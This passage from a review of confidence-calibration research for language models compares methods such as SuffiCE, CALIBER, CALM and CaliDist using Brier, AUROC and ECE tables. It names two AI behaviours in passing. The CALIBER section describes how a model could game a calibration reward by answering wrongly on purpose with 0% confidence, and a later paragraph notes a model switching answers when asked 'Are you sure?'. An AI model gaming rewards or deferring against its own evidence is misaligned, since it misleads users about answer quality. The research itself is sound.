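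The formula treats the two answers as independent, although the later checkpoint continues the earlier one's training and usually repeats its answers. Wang and colleagues argue that this dependence matters little here, because the two answers always differ on a contrast set and the formula needs only the relative chances of the two remaining outcomes. A correction fitted to the data gave similar results. They also report how often the right answer has the higher confidence, a measure that doesn't depend on the formula.

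The correction can hide overconfidence because it divides the odds of one confidence by the odds of the other. Confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 are odds of 4 and 1.5, with a ratio of 2.67. If a model exaggerated by doubling both odds, it would report 0.89 and 0.75, but the ratio and the corrected values would be the same. A contrast set can therefore show whether confidence changes when knowledge changes, but a test on the full set of questions is needed to show whether the overall level of confidence is right.

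The experiments used the open models Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Marin 8B. One method measured how much of a checkpoint's probability went to answers with the same meaning, a form of agreement among samples. To see how well a method could do, the researchers also trained an add-on to state confidence, using the same checkpoints they were testing. The table gives AUROC for Marin 8B on Jeopardy questions and for Olmo 3 7B on trivia.

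| Method | Marin, full set | Marin, contrast set | Olmo, full set | Olmo, contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.886 | 0.760 | 0.884 | 0.733 |
| Add-on trained on the tested checkpoints | 0.890 | 0.825 | 0.890 | 0.795 |

The two methods perform almost equally on the full sets, but agreement does clearly worse on the contrast sets. The gap is more serious than it looks, because always trusting the later checkpoint would score 0.735 on Marin's contrast set. When the researchers gave equal weight to cases where the later checkpoint was right and where it was wrong, agreement favoured the right answer in 67% of Marin's pairs, while the trained add-on did so in 73%.

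Another comparison shows that confidence can score well on the full set without taking a model's answers into account. The researchers reused an early checkpoint's confidence for later checkpoints without looking at the later checkpoints' answers. On trivia, this still gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on the full set, because questions tend to stay easy or hard throughout training. The AUROC on the contrast set was exactly 0.5.

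### Designs that avoid the problem

The same problem arises when a researcher builds a challenge set by trying many edits and keeping those that make the model answer wrongly. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with the evidence and 40% without it, and reports those figures as its confidence. If the researcher keeps only the questions it gets right with the evidence and wrong without it, the model will look underconfident by 20 points on the originals and overconfident by 40 on the edited versions. The correction for pairs would not help, because it also requires the cases that the model gets wrong with the evidence and right without it.

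A challenge set can avoid creating overconfidence if its edits are fixed in advance, because the choice of edits then depends only on what the model will see. The builder decides to remove a date or replace a register with a memoir, applies the edit to every seed item, and keeps all the valid results, whether models pass or fail. A model that reports its true chance of being right for each version will then look calibrated, apart from sampling error. If a model looks overconfident on such items, the cause is how it responds to the evidence. In the REFUTE pilot, which withheld every paper, the models were underconfident on average, so this kind of test can find underconfidence as well as overconfidence.

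The choice of seed items can reintroduce selection bias. RefusalBench starts from questions that its models had answered correctly, which makes the originals look easier than comparable questions would. Some of the drop in accuracy after an edit may therefore be a return to the models' usual accuracy. Collecting fresh answers to the originals removes the part of this bias that comes from lucky answers. Drawing the seeds at random from a defined collection, as Gigerenzer and colleagues did with cities, would remove the rest. LifeEval and the coin problems go further, because their builders know the correct confidence for every item.

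Researchers who need many failures, for instance to study what causes them, can still recover a fair estimate if they record how they sampled. In the opening example, they could keep all 100 wrong answers and a random 90 of the 900 right ones. Accuracy on this test would be only 47%, but counting each right answer ten times would restore the original 90%. Humanity's Last Exam can't be reweighted this way because it includes none of the rejected questions.

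Even a well-built challenge set has a much higher proportion of questions with weak evidence than most people's questions do. If a model is overconfident by 40 points when the evidence is weak and calibrated otherwise, a set split evenly between the two cases will show average overconfidence of 20 points. For a user whose evidence is weak in one question out of twenty, the average would be 2 points. If results are reported separately for each kind of evidence, readers can calculate the average for their own mix of questions.

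## What reduces overconfidence, and does the gain survive a shift?

A developer can reduce overconfidence by lowering a model's confidence in every answer. But if that confidence didn't vary with the strength of the evidence before, it still won't, and a user who nearly always supplies good evidence may now get confidence estimates that are too low. A good remedy should make confidence vary with the strength of the evidence and keep working on data unlike the data used to fit it, but few studies test both.

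### Training on success rates across evidence states

Li, Shung and Stadie, who defined evidence-state calibration, published a training method for it in October 2026, called SuffiCE (Sufficiency Confidence Estimation). It starts from the confidence score in their tests, the probability of A (answer now) relative to S (seek more). Before training, this is only the model's preference between two letters. SuffiCE turns it into an estimate of success:

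1. The researchers build four to eight evidence states for each question.
2. The unchanged model answers ten times from each state. The share of right answers, p, becomes the target.
3. A copy of the model with a small trainable add-on learns to bring its confidence, c, close to the target by minimizing −p log c − (1 − p) log(1 − c).

If four of the ten answers are right, the loss is 0.67 at 40% confidence and 2.77 at 99%. Success rates estimated from ten answers are rough, but their errors average out over many states, so the expected loss is still lowest when the confidence c equals the true rate. Li, Shung and Stadie also prove that the mean squared error of the confidence is at most half the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. This bound holds only for the kinds of state that the loss averages over, so it doesn't extend to new data.

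The results for Kimi K2.6 on MIMIC, the emergency admissions, show why rescaling is not enough.

| Confidence | Brier | AUROC | Change correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.219 | 0.686 | 0.320 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.124 | 0.686 | 0.296 |
| After SuffiCE | 0.105 | 0.844 | 0.474 |

Platt scaling achieves five sixths of the improvement in Brier score, but only SuffiCE changes which cases have the least certain predictions. Platt scaling keeps the cases in the same order, so a doctor who ordered more tests for the tenth of patients with the least certain predictions would pick the same patients as before.

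The next table gives the scores before and after SuffiCE for all four models. Each model's targets are its own success rates, so the rows are not comparable with each other.

| Model | MIMIC, Brier | MIMIC, AUROC | MedQA, Brier | MedQA, AUROC | MuSiQue, Brier | MuSiQue, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.219 → 0.105 | 0.69 → 0.84 | 0.223 → 0.141 | 0.71 → 0.80 | 0.184 → 0.134 | 0.75 → 0.79 |
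| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.127 → 0.080 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.143 → 0.091 | 0.74 → 0.83 | 0.182 → 0.092 | 0.74 → 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.124 → 0.098 | 0.69 → 0.82 | 0.268 → 0.107 | 0.75 → 0.82 | 0.197 → 0.078 | 0.75 → 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.143 → 0.085 | 0.76 → 0.83 | 0.132 → 0.103 | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.122 → 0.086 | 0.78 → 0.82 |

Before training, Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on all three datasets, while Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6 were underconfident on all three. A remedy that only lowers confidence would have made the larger models' calibration worse.

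Confidence also followed the evidence more closely. One MuSiQue question asks when the people who first brought slaves to New York reached the country where *The Lord of the Rings* was filmed. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Facts shown | Right answers | Untrained confidence | After SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12% | 2% |
| The films were shot in New Zealand | 0% | 15% | 3% |
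| The Dutch brought the slaves | 0% | 65% | 6% |
| Both of these | 0% | 98% | 16% |
| Both, and the date the Dutch arrived | 30% | 96% | 34% |

The incomplete states were essential. Qwen3.5-9B trained for equally long on complete evidence only had a worse Brier score than SuffiCE on every dataset. On MIMIC, its score was 0.130, slightly worse than with no training.

### What carries over to another dataset

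To test SuffiCE under a shift, Li, Shung and Stadie trained Qwen3.5-9B on one clinical dataset and tested it on the other.

| Test | Measure | Untrained | Trained on the other dataset | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Brier | 0.268 | 0.189 | 0.107 |
| MedQA | AUROC | 0.746 | 0.779 | 0.815 |
| MIMIC | Brier | 0.124 | 0.167 | 0.098 |
| MIMIC | AUROC | 0.689 | 0.746 | 0.819 |

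Discrimination and the change correlation improved in both directions, but calibration did not. The model's confidence stayed close to the success rate of its training data, which was 84% on MIMIC and 50% on MedQA. So after training on MedQA, it was much too cautious on MIMIC, where 81% of its answers were right. A 30-point gap in average confidence is enough to add 0.09 to a Brier score.

This failure is easier to repair than poor discrimination. If the model ranks the cases correctly and only its probabilities are off, Platt scaling on some labelled cases from the new hospital could correct them. The researchers did not try this, and someone would still have to collect the labels.

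### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, added rewards for calibration to the usual reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers. Their model states its confidence twice, once before it reasons and once after it answers, and each figure has its own target. For every question, the model makes several attempts. If six out of ten are right, the target for the early figure is 60% in all ten attempts, because nothing in the question reveals which attempt will succeed. The target for the later figure is 100% after a right answer and 0% after a wrong one. The total reward for an attempt is

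correctness + valid format + [1 − (early confidence − success rate)²] + [1 − (later confidence − correctness)²].

The correctness term is necessary because a model could otherwise earn the full calibration reward by giving wrong answers on purpose and stating 0% confidence. The early figure was also hard to train alongside the other rewards, because this kind of training relies on differences between attempts at the same question, and the early target is the same for every attempt. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained the early figure alone for the first 100 or 400 of 500 steps, depending on the model.

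They trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with numerical answers. They then tested the later confidence on new mathematics problems and on three unfamiliar tasks: graduate-level science questions (GPQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and obscure facts (SimpleQA). The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Test | 7B, rewarded for right answers only | 7B, CALIBER | 30B, rewarded for right answers only | 30B, CALIBER |
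|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.211 | 0.028 | 0.162 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.609 | 0.093 | 0.400 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.317 | 0.082 | 0.418 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.789 | 0.296 | 0.942 | 0.399 |

Training that rewarded only right answers made ECE worse than in the starting model on every test, while CALIBER greatly reduced it. Much of the gain survived the move from mathematics to science and trivia. On SimpleQA, both models were still far too confident. Only 5% of their answers were right, so giving every answer 5% confidence would have produced a Brier score of about 0.05, compared with CALIBER's 0.163 and 0.214.

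On GPQA, the training lowered the 7B model's confidence to about the right level without helping it tell right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE fell to 0.093, but its AUROC was 0.585, compared with 0.584 before any of this training. Its Brier score was 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have had by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. The 30B model did get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.731.

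Matching each figure to its own target seems to matter most under a shift. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the 7B model was slightly better calibrated on mathematics (an ECE of 0.024) but much worse on SimpleQA (0.529). A developer who looked only at the mathematics results would have chosen the version with swapped targets.

CALIBER did not vary the evidence for a question, so it can't show whether confidence would follow such a change. The nearest measure is how far the model revised its early confidence figure after reasoning. On the unfamiliar tasks, the 7B model's revisions were in the right direction but small. On average, it raised the figure by 5 points when its answer was right and lowered it by 4 when its answer was wrong.

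### Making predictions less concentrated

Like the noise warm-up for image networks, CALM lowers confidence without checking whether particular answers are right. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, designed it to raise the entropy of a model's predictions:

entropy = −Σ p_k log p_k.

With four options, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% have an entropy of 0.17, probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% have 0.94, and equal probabilities have the maximum of 1.39. Raising entropy without limit would make the model useless, so CALM works on two levels. The inner level fine-tunes the model on correct answers, using a loss that scales and shifts each token's score. The outer level chooses the scales and shifts to raise entropy on other questions, which need no labels, while keeping the model close to its best fit on the task.

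Jin and colleagues tested four older open models on multiple-choice questions. They fitted each correction either on general instructions (a shift) or on similar multiple-choice questions (no shift). The table gives expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling, shift | CALM, shift | Temperature scaling, no shift | CALM, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.175 |
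| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.253 |

Temperature scaling worked better than CALM for every model when there was no shift. After a shift, CALM was better for three of the four models, and temperature scaling made two models worse than no correction did. But CALM left Llama and Mistral better calibrated after a shift than without one. This suggests that it lowers confidence by an amount that depends on the training data and sometimes happens to be right, rather than learning when a model should be unsure. The results for Llama and Mistral also varied more between training runs than those for the other two models.

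Jin and colleagues trained on one set of free-form factual questions and tested on another. CALM lowered the average calibration error from 0.085 to 0.067, but it did not improve calibration for OLMo. In their main results, they don't measure discrimination or response to evidence.

### Asking for confidence before the answer

Some methods change only how a researcher obtains a model's confidence, not the model itself. Since models rate answers more highly when the answers appear to be their own, one remedy is to ask for confidence before the model answers. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) showed models ten questions and asked how many they could answer correctly, then had them answer the questions in a separate prompt. They call this answer-free confidence estimation. The table compares it with asking for an answer and a confidence together,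 on one subject where accuracy was about 90% or higher and another where it was below 40%.

| Model | College biology, together | College biology, separate | Expert chemistry, together | Expert chemistry, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.014 | 0.171 | 0.507 | 0.222 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.042 | 0.171 | 0.518 | 0.217 |
| GPT-4o | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.485 | 0.161 |

Across nine subjects, separate prompts lowered the average ECE from 0.27 to 0.15 for Llama, from 0.33 to 0.14 for Claude and from 0.23 to 0.13 for GPT-4o. (The paper's text lists a 58% reduction for GPT-4o, but its figures for each subject show that this was Claude's.) Grouping the questions does not fully explain the gain, because when the models answered the same ten questions first and then estimated their score, the averages were higher than with separate prompts, at 0.25, 0.39 and 0.18 respectively.

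Llama and Claude still gave similar estimates for easy and hard subjects. Their confidence was lower overall, which helped on hard questions and hurt on easy ones. Only GPT-4o's estimates became noticeably more sensitive to difficulty. A single estimate for ten questions also can't show which answers to doubt.

### Distractor answers

People become less overconfident when they consider why they might be wrong. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tried something similar with nine models, giving them four answers to choose from, one right and three plausible but wrong. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.450 to 0.037, but its accuracy also rose from 35% to 73% because the right answer was now in the prompt. If GPT-4o was overconfident at every confidence level without the options, its average confidence was about 80% without them and at most 77% with them.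 On that assumption, nearly all the improvement came from the easier task rather than from greater caution.

The options also nearly eliminated abstention. GPT-4o declined 7.9% of the SimpleQA questions without them and 0.02% with them. On TriviaQA, which was already easy, the options slightly worsened ECE for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. Users who need to ask a question also generally can't supply the right answer as one of the options.

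Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, use distractors without revealing the answer. Their method applies to tasks with a fixed set of labels. After the model chooses one, the method repeats the question with a misleading hint in favour of each other label, for instance that Wikipedia gives it as the answer. If the model switches easily, its first answer was less likely to be right. The method computes

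instability μ = average over the hints of the new confidence if the answer changed, and 0 if it did not,

confidence change δ = |original confidence − average confidence after the hints|,

reliability λ = (1 − μ) / (δ + a tiny constant).

Suppose a model chooses one of three labels with 90% confidence. After one hint it switches labels with 60% confidence, and after the other it keeps its answer with 80% confidence. Then μ is 0.30, δ is 0.20 and λ is 3.5. The method puts λ on a scale from 0 to 10, converts it into a factor between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve, and multiplies the original confidence by that factor. The method can therefore correct overconfidence but not underconfidence.

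For Qwen3 8B, CaliDist lowered average ECE over seven tasks from 0.263 to between 0.038 and 0.052, depending on the type of hint. It also raised AUROC by 4 to 10 points on the four tasks where Jawad and Caragea report it, which no rescaling could do. For GPT-4o mini, ECE based on token probabilities fell from 0.206 to about 0.03 or 0.04. With stated confidence, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly improved.

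The formula may explain this. If a model follows both hints and gives 90% confidence every time, μ is 0.9 but δ is 0, so the least reliable behaviour gets a reliability score, λ, of about a billion. Token probabilities are almost never exactly equal, but models often repeat the same round number when they state their confidence.

Jawad and Caragea fitted the curve's two parameters on 200 labelled examples for each task. Parameters fitted on two easier tasks also improved calibration on two harder ones, so some of the gain survived that shift. But a model can switch answers for reasons other than weak knowledge. If it defers as readily as GPT-5.2 did when asked "Are you sure?", a switch is weaker evidence of an error.

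### Agreement between samples

Agreement among many answers to the same question can be used to estimate a model's confidence without labels, but generating those answers is slow. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) needs only two answers per question during preparation and one in use. Each question gets a score, which can be the model's token probability or a prediction of agreement learned from its internal state. Because a single pair of answers can only match or differ, the method measures how often pairs match across questions with similar scores. If the second answer matches the first on 70 of 100 such questions, confidence in those answers should be about 70%, to the extent that agreement indicates correctness.

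Their tests under a shift used different languages, mathematics sets and factual question sets for preparation and testing. The table gives ECE, averaged over up to nine reasoning models.

| Confidence | Language | Mathematics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, uncorrected | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Token probability, rescaled to match agreement | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
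| Score learned from agreement | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement with 100 further samples | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

Rescaling again proved fragile, doing worse on mathematics than no correction. The learned score held up better but still lost nearly all of its gain under the shift. Its ECE on mathematics was 0.046 without a shift, against 0.102 for the uncorrected token probability, and 0.095 with a shift, against 0.101.

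Even 100 samples left a sizeable error on factual questions, because models can repeat the same wrong answer. Zollo and colleagues prove that, without a shift, their method's confidence approaches the true rate of agreement as the number of preparation questions grows. However, halving the proof's bound on the gap between confidence and agreement takes more than 64 times as many questions, and nothing guarantees that agreement matches accuracy.

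### Training on counterfactual examples

A developer could also train a model on edited examples like those in a challenge set. In *CATFOOD*, Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) made an early attempt at this with RoBERTa, a small language model that finds answers in a passage. They had larger models write some 50,000 to 70,000 new questions and answers, added them to the training data, and tested RoBERTa on six question sets from other sources. Accuracy and calibration both improved on these sets, and the gains were larger when the new questions were more varied.

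For calibration, Sachdeva and colleagues used a separate classifier that predicts whether RoBERTa's answer is right. The classifier did better when it also received information about which words had influenced the answer. But their counterfactuals paired each new question with another passage, and a filter removed questions that the passage could not answer. RoBERTa therefore never received the same question with its evidence missing, so the improvement doesn't show that confidence had come to depend on the evidence.

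Training that does include weakened evidence has a different risk, which is that a model can learn the edits instead of the evidence. Suppose every weak item in a training set replaces a parish register with a memoir. The model can get all of them right by giving 60% confidence whenever the word "memoir" appears. It would then give too much confidence to an anonymous letter and too little to a memoir based on a diary. The network that Kaushik and colleagues trained on rewritten film reviews had this kind of problem, since it did much worse on the original reviews.

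SuffiCE has some protection against this. On MuSiQue, the added distractors hide how much useful evidence a state contains, and no sub-question appears in both training and test data. Li, Shung and Stadie also compared cases with the same kind of evidence, such as all patients with only a history, where recognizing the kind of state can't help. On MIMIC, the correlation between Qwen3.5-9B's confidence and its success among such cases rose from 0.14 to 0.45. On MuSiQue it rose only from 0.19 to 0.23, so most of the gain there came from recognizing whether the deciding paragraph was present. That skill is useful, but the test items withheld paragraphs in the same way as the training items. The study does not show whether the model would also become less confident when a source was unreliable or two sources disagreed.

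### What the remedies cost

Better confidence saves a user from wrong answers only if the model declines some questions, which also loses some right answers. In SuffiCE, a model that answered only the half of the MedQA cases it was most confident about got 74% of them right. Qwen3.5-9B gets 50 of 100 cases right when it answers them all. At 74% accuracy on its most confident half, it would give 37 right answers and 13 wrong ones, so declining the other half would avoid 37 wrong answers and lose 13 right ones. With the untrained confidence, it would avoid 33 wrong answers and lose 17 right ones.

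Training can also reduce accuracy on the questions a model does answer. CALIBER lowered accuracy on mathematics by 0.9 and 1.6 points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. With an earlier method that rewards only the confidence stated after the answer, the 30B model scored 43% on GPQA instead of 60%. With CALM, Mistral's accuracy after a shift fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, and Llama lost almost 6 points on a set of general language tests.

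The methods need different amounts of computation and labelled data.

| Method | Labelled questions | Work before use | Extra work in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuffiCE | Yes | Ten answers per evidence state (15,000 for MuSiQue), then fine-tuning | One reading of the prompt |
| CALIBER | Yes | 500 steps of reinforcement learning | Two short numbers per answer |
| Answer-free estimation | No | None | One prompt per ten questions |
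| CaliDist | 200 per task | Fitting two parameters | At least one prompt per rejected label |
| Score learned from agreement | No | 800 answers | Almost none |
| Agreement with 100 samples | No | None | 100 answers per question |

Methods that take the least compute to run are often worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. In the study by Zollo and colleagues, the score learned from pairs of answers had an average AUROC of 0.685 without a shift, compared with 0.836 for agreement with 100 samples. The learned score's ECE was slightly better.

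A remedy can achieve low calibration error and still leave a model's confidence almost unable to separate right answers from wrong ones. Finlay and colleagues also trained their 30B model with a reward only for the confidence it stated before reasoning. On mathematics, its ECE was 0.023, nearly the same as CALIBER's 0.022. But its AUROC was 0.508, so its confidence was almost useless for finding the 17% of answers that were wrong.
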